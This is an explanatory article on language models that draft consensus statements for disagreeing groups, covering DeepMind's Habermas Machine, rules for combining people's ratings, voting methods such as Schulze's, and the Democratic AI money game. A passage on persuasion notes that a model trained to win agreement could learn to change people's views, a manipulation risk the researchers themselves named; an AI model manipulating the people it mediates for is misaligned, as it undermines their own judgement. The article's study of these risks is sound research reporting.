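# Language models that write consensus statements for groups who disagree

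## What the researchers set out to do, and the ideas needed to follow them

A consensus statement is a short text written so that all or most members of a group will endorse it. Mediators, committees and citizens' juries produce such texts by talking until people agree on the wording. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained a language model to draft them from the written opinions of four or five people on a political question. A successor, the Habermas Machine, did the same for small groups drawn from several thousand people in the United Kingdom, and let them send back criticisms of the draft. Anyone who builds such a system must choose a rule for combining the judgements of people who disagree, and it is not obvious beforehand whether the choice matters.

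Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, print an example that they drew at random from the model's statements on questions that had split a group. The question was "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" One participant thought the higher limits were fine, but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, cut further and enforced better. Another said yes: fast driving pollutes more, barely shortens journeys, wears tyres into the air as fine particles and kills people. A third was mostly content, and pleased that the limits near local schools and parks were already low. (The researchers sometimes withheld an opinion or two from the model, so here it worked from three.)

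The model's statement opened "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate". It then called for stricter enforcement where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and for teaching people more about the effects of fast driving on fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement did not include one participant's call for lower limits, but it kept two of that participant's reasons, fuel efficiency and pollution, as topics for public education, which nobody had asked for. It also left out the wish for lower limits in built-up areas and made the complaint about enforcement its main point.

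### How a model comes to write such a thing

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a look back by members of the same team, calls a model with only this training a "next-word prediction machine". Prompting means getting such a model to do a task by writing a text for it to continue. DeepMind's prompt described a citizens' jury, a panel of ordinary people who deliberate on a public question. It then gave the question and the opinions, and ended with "After a good debate, the citizen's jury came to the following consensus view". The most likely continuation is a consensus statement. The researchers could also include three finished examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot.

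Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself. The researchers continue its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, in this case statements that earlier participants had rated as well written, until it tends to produce similar text.

A reward model outputs a number that predicts how much people would like a given piece of writing, so researchers can score far more drafts than anyone could pay people to read. They can then train the writing model to produce text that scores highly, or have it write many drafts and keep the one that scores best. DeepMind used the second method, called reranking.

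### One typical user

By 2022, training on human ratings was already the standard way to make a language model useful. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and compare outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to those of the original with 175 billion.

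But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money, most comparisons were judged by just one contractor each. Their differing judgments all went into the same score. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that nobody can train a system to fit everyone's preferences at once, and that the average rater may be the wrong target when a text mostly affects a minority.

Bakker and colleagues started from the argument that existing methods fit a model to one "prototypical" user, as if everyone had the same preferences. That is reasonable for summarising an article, because raters can check the summary against the article. It fails on a question like whether to renationalise the railways, where two well-informed people can give opposite answers without either being mistaken. Disagreement between raters then can't be treated as error in measuring a true answer.

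Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) later proved, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that a single reward model, if it learns in the standard way from enough comparisons between randomly paired options, ranks the options by Borda count. This old voting rule here scores each option by its average chance of beating each of the others. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid scheme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

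An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose 80% of users are well off and get a benefit of 1 from a page about campus life and 0 from a page about the grant, while the other 20% get 0 from the campus life page and 10 from the grant page. The grant page wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower, even though its average benefit is 2 and the campus life page's is 0.8. Comparisons record which option a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Developers who pool their raters' comparisons are therefore in effect running a vote, whether or not they meant to, under rules they did not choose.

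In DeepMind's consensus work, the reward model predicts only how strongly a person who wrote a given opinion would agree with a given statement. It produces a separate score for each member of the group, and the researchers combine the scores with a formula they choose and can change. People can therefore inspect and argue about how the judgements are combined, which would otherwise be hidden in the training data.

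*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that developers still average preferences into one reward model and that no widely available system uses the newer methods yet. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) sort the research field called "pluralistic alignment" by three aims: to cover the range of views people hold, to follow a particular perspective on request, or to reproduce how common each view is in a population. A consensus statement is one text for one small group and has none of these aims. Wu and Bodhwani warn that producing one broadly acceptable response is different from representing what people think.

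### Ratings, win rates and intervals

Nearly all the evidence on these statements comes from people rating them on a seven-point agreement scale: strongly disagree (1), disagree (2), somewhat disagree (3), neutral (4), somewhat agree (5), agree (6) and strongly agree (7). A second scale, for the quality of the writing, runs from terrible to excellent. In another of the 2022 examples, four people were asked whether to ban smoking in the home, and the model's statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home. Two of them strongly agreed (7), one somewhat agreed (5), and the fourth, who had wanted a ban everywhere, somewhat disagreed (3). The mean score was 5.5 and the lowest was 3, so the statement looks better when judged by its mean than by its lowest score.

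Before writing anything, participants also rated a position statement, the question turned into a claim ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"). If at least one member took the opposite side from the rest, the researchers counted the question as divisive for that group. The speed-limit question was divisive in this sense.

Researchers often compare two systems by win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins, leaving out ties. In the 2022 consensus work, the system whose statements got the higher average rating from a group won that comparison. A win rate of 50% means the two systems are level. Win rates don't measure the margin, so a system rated a tenth of a point higher in every group would have a win rate of 100%.

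Win rates come from samples, so researchers report them with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeats of the experiment. When Bakker and colleagues compared a prompt with three examples against one with none, the prompt with examples won 51.4% of the time, with an interval from 44.9% to 58.3%. Since 50% lies well inside that range, the experiment did not establish which prompt was better. It also did not establish that they were equally good, because a true win rate of 57% would fit the data too. By contrast, the contractors in the OpenAI study preferred the largest fine-tuned model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points, so the direction of their preference is clear.

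### Three studies and the people behind them

The consensus work grew out of a study of an online investment game. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, a preprint of January 2022, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to share out the game's proceeds in whatever way would win the most votes from the players. The consensus paper followed in November 2022. In October 2024, *Science* published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, in which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 participants. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Although the evidence is of several kinds, most of it comes from one circle of colleagues. Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford and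 DeepMind, is an author of all three papers, as are Matthew Botvinick and Lucy Campbell-Gillingham. Raphael Koster led the game study and also worked on the *Science* paper. Michiel Bakker, Michael Henry Tessler, Martin Chadwick and Hannah Sheahan worked on both of the systems that write statements.

One motive for moving from the game to the statements appears in the summary that DeepMind released when a journal published the game study in July 2022. In it, Koster and colleagues acknowledged that majority voting puts the majority's preferences ahead of the minority's, and called for more work on the trade-off. A vote between two ready-made policies leaves the losers with nothing, whereas the author of a text can reword it to give them something. Summerfield gave a more practical motive in an interview for The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024), saying that citizens'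 juries can work well, but that only so many people fit around a table and only one can talk at a time.

Both statement-writing systems run on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind introduced in March 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 smaller models and concluded that, to make the best use of computing power, the amount of training text should grow in step with the size of the model. By that standard, existing large models had been trained on far too little text. They built Chinchilla to test this conclusion. It was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, was trained on more than four times as much text, and outperformed it. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, which was the best result at the time.

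Chinchilla is now far behind current models, so weaknesses in its prose or reasoning are poor evidence of how a current model would perform. The 2022 system could take in only a handful of opinions at once, whereas Tessler and colleagues estimated that Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, had room for a thousand. Still, when they compared their fine-tuned Chinchilla with the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had only a prompt to work from, the evidence favoured Chinchilla. At least in 2024, training for this one task made up for much of the older model's disadvantage.

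### Neither a summary nor an attempt to persuade

A consensus statement is judged differently from a summary, although it was natural for Summerfield to say in that interview that the machine's output "summarised their collective opinion". A fair summary of the speed-limit opinions would report that two people were broadly content and one wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths, and an outsider could check it against the originals. A consensus statement takes a position on behalf of the group, and only the group can say whether it succeeds. Bakker and colleagues make much the same distinction. Earlier programs for condensing opinions, mostly product and film reviews, relied on third parties to judge the result and never went back to the people who wrote the opinions.

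One of the researchers' examples shows how much a consensus statement can differ from a summary. Five people gave their opinions on whether the government should subsidise house prices. One firmly opposed the idea, arguing that prices find their own level and that a house should be a reward for saving. The model's statement supported subsidies, and after its opening sentence it copied one supporter's opinion almost word for word, including the remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle". This is plainly a bad summary of the five opinions, but whether it is a bad consensus statement depends on how the five people rated it, since a group might well endorse the words of its most persuasive member.

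By 2024 the distinction between agreeing with a group statement and finding it fair had become less sharp. Tessler and colleagues allow that a person might endorse a statement without sharing its position, because it fairly describes the remaining disagreement. They asked participants "do you personally agree with this statement?", and a participant could answer yes for either reason.

Persuasion is harder to keep out. In principle, a persuader tries to change people's views, while the writer of a consensus statement changes the text to fit them. DeepMind did not train its model to favour any position, and the reward model scored each candidate against what a person had written before seeing it. But the training signal was agreement, and readers may agree with a statement because it matches what they already thought or because it has just changed their minds. The ratings don't distinguish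 the two. Bakker and colleagues also worried that people might use the quality of the writing as a stand-in for agreement, which could let a confident and fluent participant pull the consensus their way. They named manipulation as a risk of any system that learns to win agreement. The 2022 study did not measure people's positions again after they had seen the statements. The 2024 study did, and many participants' positions had changed.

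## Theory: rules for combining the judgements of several people

A reward model can predict how strongly each member of a group would agree with each draft, but five predictions per draft do not yet pick a winner. Suppose the model has scored three statements for five people on the seven-point agreement scale:

| Statement | Five people's scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
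| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.80 | 4.74 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.40 | 5.22 | 3 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.80 | 4.78 | 4 |

Four of the five people strongly agree with statement A, and the fifth strongly disagrees. Four somewhat agree with C, and the fifth is neutral. B lies in between. The utilitarian rule picks A, which has the highest mean score. The Nash rule picks B, which has the highest product of scores, or equivalently the highest geometric mean (here the fifth root of the product). The Rawlsian rule picks C, whose lowest score is higher than that of A or B. A developer could therefore publish any of the three statements, depending on the rule, even with the same models and the same participants' opinions.

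### One formula for three rules

Bakker and colleagues took these rules from welfare economics, where all three are cases of a single formula:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here u_1 to u_n are the scores of the n people, and α is a number the developer sets at zero or above. The formula raises each score to the power 1 − α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/(1 − α) to give the group score. At α = 1 the last step would require dividing by zero, so the group score is the geometric mean, which the formula approaches as α nears 1.

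The higher α is, the more inequality lowers the group score. At α = 0 the group score is the ordinary mean, so a point counts the same whoever gains it. At α = 2 each score enters the average as its reciprocal. A's one dissenter then contributes 1 to the sum and the four enthusiasts together contribute 4/7, so A's group score falls to 3.18, behind B's 5.00 and C's 4.76. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score matters. This is the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for whatever arrangement is best for the worst-off. In the example, A has the highest group score until α reaches about 0.56, B until just past 3, and C after that.

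Oddly, the Rawlsian rule, which is the extreme case, ranks C and a statement that scores 7, 7, 7, 7, 4 equally, because both have a lowest score of 4.

Bakker and colleagues justify the formula with a result from the economist Hervé Moulin: any welfare function that satisfies six desirable axioms belongs to this family. The conditions economists usually impose here are modest:

- Swapping two people's scores should not change the group score.
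- Raising one person's score should not lower it.
- Tiny changes in the scores should not make it jump.
- Multiplying everybody's scores by the same number should not change which statement comes out ahead.
- Moving a point from a high scorer to a low scorer, without reversing their order, should not make the group worse off. (This keeps α from going below zero, where the formula would favour unequal scores.)
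- A person who gives two statements the same score should have no influence on which of them ranks higher.

The median fails the last condition. Suppose two people score one statement 1 and 5 and another 3 and 3, and a third person gives both statements the same score. If that score is 1, the medians are 1 and 3 and the second statement wins. If it is 7, the medians are 5 and 3 and the first wins. The axioms exclude such rules but do not determine α, and choosing it is a moral question about how much weight a dissenter should get.

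### What the scores have to mean

Bakker and colleagues made two assumptions "for simplicity". The first is that scores are cardinal, meaning that they measure strength of agreement, so the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. The second is that scores are comparable between people, so one person's 6 expresses as much agreement as another's. Neither assumption is obviously true, because a reserved person may never go above "agree" on the scale. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, note that the Nash rule also needs scores that are never negative, and the raw output of a reward model has no fixed zero.

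Adding up scores also rewards exaggeration. In the example, the fifth person gives B a 3. If that person claimed to rate it 7, B's mean would rise from 5.4 to 6.2 and the utilitarian rule would choose B over A. Looking back in 2026, Tessler and colleagues called comparing strength of preference between people "questionable" and warned that participants might overstate their likes and dislikes to gain an advantage. Participants in their system don't enter scores for the model to add up, so they would have to exaggerate in the wording of their written opinions.

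Rankings avoid both assumptions. The Habermas Machine turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and then simulates an election. In the example, four ballots read A, B, C and the fifth reads C, B, A, so A beats each of the others by four votes to one. If the fifth person exaggerates their liking for B, their ballot becomes B, C, A, and A still wins by the same margin. This protection is only partial, because when three or more options can win, every ranked rule except letting one voter dictate sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s.

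Rankings discard how strongly people agree or disagree with each statement. If the fifth person had rated C 7, B 6 and A 5, the five ballots would be the same, although everyone would then agree with A. With the original scores, the ranked vote elects a statement that one person in five strongly rejects, and no one could tell this from the ballots.

### When majorities run in a circle

The natural way to count rankings is to compare the options two at a time. If one option beats every other, it is the Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, and many voting theorists think it should win. But there may be no such option. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, gives an example with 21 voters and four options, here P, Q, R and S:

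- 8 voters rank them P, R, S, Q
- 2 voters rank them Q, P, S, R
- 4 voters rank them R, S, Q, P
- 4 voters rank them S, Q, P, R
- 3 voters rank them S, R, Q, P

P beats R by 14 to 7, R beats Q by 15 to 6, and Q beats P by 13 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle. S beats P and Q but loses to R, so every option loses to at least one other.

The Schulze method resolves the circle by counting indirect victories. It works like this:

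1. For each pair of options, draw an arrow from the winner to the loser and label it with the number of voters on the winning side.
2. Look for paths, which are chains of arrows leading from one option to another. A path is as strong as its weakest arrow.
3. For each pair, find the strongest path in each direction. The option with the stronger path ranks higher.
4. Elect the option that no other option outranks.

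| Pair | Head to head | Strongest path each way | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and R | R wins 12–9 | S→Q→P→R: 13; R→S: 12 | S |
| S and P | S wins 11–10 | S→Q→P: 13; P→R→S: 12 | S |
| S and Q | S wins 19–2 | S→Q: 19; Q→P→R→S: 12 | S |
| P and R | P wins 14–7 | P→R: 14; R→Q→P: 13 | P |
| P and Q | Q wins 13–8 | P→R→Q: 14; Q→P: 13 | P |
| R and Q | R wins 15–6 | R→Q: 15; Q→P→R: 13 | R |

S wins, even though R beat it directly. R's majority over S was 12 voters, while every link in the chain from S through Q and P to R has a majority of at least 13. The final order is S, P, R, Q. An order made this way can never contain a cycle, because two paths joined end to end make a path at least as strong as the weaker of the two. Schulze proves from this that there is always at least one winner. There can be more than one. In a group of five, every majority is 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so paths often tie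 and the system needs a tie-break.

S also has the mildest worst defeat of the four options, 12 to 9. The older Simpson-Kramer method elects the option with the mildest worst defeat, and it agreed with Schulze's method almost 99% of the time in random simulations that Schulze cites. Both methods elect the Condorcet winner when one exists. Schulze devised his method to fix some known faults in Simpson-Kramer, one of which matters a great deal when a machine writes the options.

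### Copies and near-copies

Suppose seven voters choose between A, B and a near-copy of A called A′. Two rank them A, A′, B; two rank them A′, A, B; and three rank them B, A, A′. If only first choices count, B wins with three votes, because A and A′ split the other four evenly. Without A′, A would have beaten B by four votes to three.

Other rules have the opposite fault, where adding a near-copy of an option can help that option win. One is the Borda count, which standard reward-model training in effect follows. It gives an option a point each time a voter ranks another option below it. If three voters prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, X wins by three points to two. If we then add Y′, which every voter ranks just below Y, Y gains a point from all five voters and X gains a point from only three, so Y wins by seven points to six.

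A language model that drafts sixteen statements from the same five opinions will tend to produce several versions of the same idea. Tessler and colleagues prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to vary the drafts. If the model wrote four versions of a popular compromise, they might split the first-place votes and lose under first-place counting, whereas under Borda the extra versions might help one of them win.

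Voting theorists call options clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. A and A′ are clones in the seven-voter example. Under a rule that is independent of clones, adding or removing a clone can't change whether the winner comes from the set of clones. Schulze proves that his method has this property. It does because clones have identical results against every option outside the set, so a path through a copy is no stronger than one through the original. According to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), Ranked Pairs is the only other well-established rule that is both independent of clones and monotonic (moving an option up on a ballot never makes it lose).

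The welfare functions avoid this problem because they score each draft independently, so adding a copy of A doesn't change B's score. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of scores, so it has to get this protection from its voting rule.

They recovered only part of it, because the guarantee covers only exact clones. In another example with seven voters, two rank B between A and A′, perhaps because A′ contains a sentence they dislike. These two rank the options A, B, A′, another two rank them A′, A, B, and the other three rank them B, A′, A. Without A′, A still beats B by four to three. With A′ on the ballot, B beats A′ by five to two and A′ beats A by five to two, so B has a path to A of strength 5, while A's path to B has strength 4. Adding the near-copy therefore changes the Schulze winner from A to B, even though five of the seven voters rank A and A′ next to each other.

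Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, also call clone independence brittle, and they object to the Schulze method on broader grounds. The Habermas Machine uses the method at two stages. First, the simulated election cuts sixteen drafts to one. After four such runs, the real participants rank the four winning drafts, and the Schulze method picks one. At both stages, a slim majority can override everybody else. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, independence of clones guarantees that the insult wins, even though the model wrote 99 acceptable statements for each unacceptable one.

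An alternative is the proportional veto core, an idea of Moulin's from the early 1980s. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the other statements to it, and the smaller the coalition, the larger that share must be. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the statements to it. To find a statement that no coalition can block, the voters can take turns striking out the remaining statement they like least until one is left. With five people and sixteen statements, each person strikes three. In the insult example, the minority prefers 99% of the statements to the insult and can easily block it.

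Chooi and colleagues tested whether the Schulze method and other voting rules elect statements that a minority could veto. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini play 100 voters with different biographies and rank 100 statements on each of six topics. They applied each rule to 20 voters and 20 statements drawn at random, then measured how far the coalition with the strongest objection exceeded the threshold for a veto, as a share of all the statements. On abortion, the worst topic for the Schulze method, the excess averaged 1.1 percentage points. It was 0.75 for Borda, under 0.1 for a veto rule, and 8.7 for first-place counting, which did worse than picking a statement at random (6.1). The Schulze method can still elect a statement that a minority could veto, but in these simulations the excess was seldom large. However, one model played every voter, and small groups of real people may split more sharply.

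### Options that nobody has written yet

The rules described so far assume that the options are fixed before anyone votes. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) begins with the limits of this assumption. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, British voters could choose the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, but nothing in between. Platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh, which *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) discusses alongside the Habermas Machine, relax this limit by letting participants propose statements and vote on one another's. A language model can also write statements that no participant thought of and predict how people would rate them.

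Fish and colleagues build voting procedures that send two kinds of query to a model. A discriminative query asks how highly a person would rate a given statement, which is what DeepMind's reward model predicts. A generative query specifies a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement, out of all possible statements, that maximizes the r-th highest rating in the set. If r is the size of the set, this is the Rawlsian rule. If r is 1, the statement only has to please one person.

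The procedure produces a slate of statements that together represent a population. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The procedure finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, and matches it to the 20 people who would rate it highest. It then sets those people aside and repeats with the remaining 80.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies balanced justified representation. In this example, that rules out a case where 20 or more people have all been matched to statements they rate below some level, say 5, although there is another statement they would all rate at least 5. If such a group existed, the whole group would still have been available when its first member was set aside, so the query could have found a statement that 20 people rate at least 5. Everyone matched to the statement it did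 find must therefore rate that statement at least 5, including the first member, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group was matched to a statement they rate below 5. The guarantee holds against every statement that anybody could write, which makes it much stronger than one that covers only sixteen drafts.

The guarantee is very weak, however, when there is only one consensus statement. If there are five people, the only group large enough to complain is all five together. Statement A passes, despite its strong dissenter, because the other four are very happy with it. The procedure itself would choose C, since with one statement it reduces to the Rawlsian rule. The guarantee protects minorities when the slate has several statements, because a large enough minority can then have its own.

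The proof also assumes that the model answers every query perfectly and can consider the entire population at once. Fish and colleagues show that if each generative query covers only an eighth of the people, a procedure may need exponentially many queries to keep the guarantee. They argue that this result relies on contrived cases, and that if people's preferences have some structure, a random sample whose size does not grow with the population is enough.

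To see how far a real model falls short of perfect answers, the researchers asked 100 US residents about abortion policy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predicted each person's rating of a statement without having seen that rating, and was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was poor at finding people who might agree with one another, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and asked the model only to write a statement for each cluster. They then showed the five statements to 100 new people and matched each person to one. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. That is a good result, though it is easier to find one's view in one of five statements than to endorse a single statement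 alongside one's opponents.

A successor paper, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), shows how much the model's errors weaken the guarantee. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that larger groups get more of the text. Suppose the model's predicted ratings are never off by more than one point and its drafts win over only 80% of the supporters that the best possible draft would. The guarantee then protects only groups at least a quarter larger than before, and only if the other statement would be more than two points better for them. No procedure can improve on the two-point margin. On a seven-point scale, two points is the difference between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", and a maximum error of one point is optimistic, since GPT-4o's average error was nearly that large. The theorem describes the worst case, and the procedures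 did considerably better in simulations with artificial errors.

Blair and Larson argue that a researcher can ask a model for the statement that best satisfies the least satisfied person, but cannot see how the model interprets the request or which parts of people's opinions it emphasises. Control over the agenda therefore passes from the organisers to the model. Blair and Larson propose applying the welfare function while the text is being written. A separate language model represents each participant and scores every possible next word, and a search looks for the sequence whose lowest score among the participants is highest.

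Chooi and colleagues found a case where the worry is justified. When their simulated voters were a mixed population, statements that a GPT model wrote as common ground were hard for any coalition to veto. When all the voters were conservatives, the statements the model wrote on abortion after reading 20 of the voters' statements exceeded the threshold for a veto by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for a statement picked at random. The excess was close to zero when the veto rule chose among statements the conservative personas had produced.

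## Votes in a game played for money: the Democratic AI study

The voters in DeepMind's investment game were people playing for money, and their votes affected how much they took home, whereas the voters in Chooi and colleagues' simulations had nothing to gain or lose by the result. Koster and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI could work out a rule for sharing money that the players would vote for, even when some had started with more than others.

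### One round under three rules

Four people play a ten-round game online. One of them, chosen at random, is the "head" player and gets 10 coins every round. The other three, the "tail" players, each get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately chooses how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a rule determines each player's share.

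Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2. The head puts in 5 coins and each tail puts in both of theirs, so the fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. Koster and colleagues took three rules from political philosophy:

- The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same.
- The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own endowment that they put in. The head gave half and the tails gave everything, so the fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The head gets one seventh of the fund and each tail gets two sevenths.

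| Rule | Fund pays head | Fund pays each tail | Head ends with | Each tail ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

All three rules showed a weakness when 756 people played under them. Under the strict egalitarian rule, each coin in the fund comes back as 0.4 coins to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 of a coin while the group gains 0.6. Players gave less as the rounds went by. Under the libertarian rule, a coin comes back to its giver as 1.6 coins, and contributions rose. But the rule does nothing about inequality. If everyone gives everything, the head ends with 16 coins and each tail with 3.2.

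Under liberal egalitarian the tails quickly learned to give, but the head's contributions stayed flat, probably because giving could leave the head worse off. If all four players give everything, the fund grows to 25.6 coins and each gets 6.4, but the head could have kept 10. When the tails give all they have, the head gains by doing the same only if each tail has more than 5 coins. A designer therefore has to help the tails without discouraging the richest player from contributing.

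### Training a rule to win votes

There are far too many possible rules to test on people one by one, so Koster and colleagues did most of the search in simulation:

1. They collected human play. The training data came to 4,809 ten-round games from pilot experiments.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network received the endowments, contributions and payouts so far and predicted how many coins one player would put in next.
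3. They trained another network to share out the fund, using reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error to raise a score. Simulated players played one game under the new rule and one under a rival rule, then voted. The score was the number of votes for the new rule. The training made 10,000 adjustments, each from about 2,000 simulated votes.
4. They tested the result on new people, added the new data to the old, and went through the steps again.

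The simulated players voted by a formula. In the pilot data, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout they had received from the fund divided by their endowment. If R is the total of this ratio over a game, the chance of a vote for rule A over rule B is

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If a simulated player gets more coins under A than under B, and the difference equals the player's endowment, the player votes for A about 80% of the time. The head player's endowment is 10 coins and a tail player's may be only 2, so 2 extra coins can sway a poor player as much as 10 sway the rich one.

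Koster and colleagues also needed a strong rival to train the new rule against, so they built a family of rules with two parameters. One sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution and how much on other people's. The other sets whether contributions count in coins or as a fraction of the endowment. Simulated players voted on pairs of rules from this family, and the liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others. The majority votes contained no cycles, such as one rule beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first.

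Koster and colleagues describe their aim as winning a majority, but the score they used added up votes across all the players, so winning two groups by three votes to one each counted the same as winning one by four to zero and tying the other. This is closer to the utilitarian rule, with each person's score reduced to 0 or 1, than to a contest for majorities.

The researchers also deliberately limited the network. It treated the four seats alike and received only the current round's endowments and contributions, so it could not penalise a player for what they did in earlier rounds. These limits let them draw the whole rule as a chart and put it into words.

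### Why the players had reason to vote honestly

Each group played ten practice rounds in which the fund paid everyone equally. The group then played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, in an order that varied between groups. The players knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B", and had to learn from experience how each worked. Then they voted, and played four more rounds for money under one of the two rules.

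The chance of replaying a rule equalled its share of the four votes. If three players voted for A and one for B, the group had a 75% chance of getting A. Each vote added 25 percentage points to the chance of the rule it was cast for, whatever the other three did, so a player who preferred A could only lose by voting for B. An ordinary majority vote between two options also gives nobody a reason to lie. But a single vote there often changes nothing, for example when the other three agree, so people have less reason to think about how they vote than they did in the lottery.

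This protects the vote but not the training. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this line of work, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that people who know their behaviour will be used to train a rule may change how they play to influence it, and the method does nothing to prevent that.

### How people voted

New players compared the AI's rule with each of the three standard rules. It won 66.2% of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule and 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule, and it led in both contests at all five levels of tail endowment.

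Liberal egalitarian was harder to beat. The published figure is 951 votes out of 1,744, or 54.5%. But the counts for the five endowments in the Koster and colleagues preprint add up to 1,768, and only that number fits the study's total of 4,776 participants, so the true share was probably 53.8%. The correction is small. The way the votes divided by endowment matters more:

| Coins per tail (head has 10) | Votes for the AI's rule over liberal egalitarian | Share | Share among simulated players |
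|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 162 of 372 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 172 of 332 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 6 | 191 of 328 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 186 of 364 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 240 of 372 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The AI's rule did best when all four players started with 10 coins, where it beat the best of the standard rules. The liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules pay exactly the same in that case. Over the four unequal endowments together, the AI's rule about matched the best standard rule, winning 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%). Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that the AI's rule won when players started out equal because it paid generous players more than their proportional share, which presumably helped people learn sooner that giving was worthwhile.

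Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference under "the most unequal conditions", where the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes, but that figure combines groups whose tail players had 2 coins each with groups whose tail players had 4. Where they had only 2, the AI's rule got 43.5%. The published significance test was one-tailed, so it could detect the AI's rule doing better than even but not worse. If all 372 votes were independent, 43.5% would be about two and a half standard errors below half. The evidence that the AI's rule lost is weaker than that, because four people who have just played a game together tend to vote alike. But a loss would fit the researchers' own simulations, which had pointed to liberal egalitarian as the best rule for this endowment.

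The simulated voters in the last column of the table predicted a narrow win of 51% or 52% at every endowment. They missed both the likely loss at one end of the range and the clear win at the other, which is a reason to be cautious about simulated voters.

Koster and colleagues also trained a rule without imitations of people, using simulated players who adjusted their contributions step by step to raise their own earnings. These players still voted by the formula from the pilot data. The resulting rule paid mostly the tails and neglected the head. When real people played under it, the heads soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the tails lost out as well. The AI's original rule won 421 of 736 votes (57.2%) against this one, though the two were level when endowments were equal. The researchers concluded that human data "may be crucial" for designing such rules.

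*The Good Shepherd* (2022), however, is some evidence that designers don't always need human data. It describes training a rule that encouraged contributions in a similar game, using only simulated players who learn as they play. When tested on 236 groups of four people, the rule performed about as well as it had in simulation. How far a designer can go without human data probably depends on how the simulated players learn.

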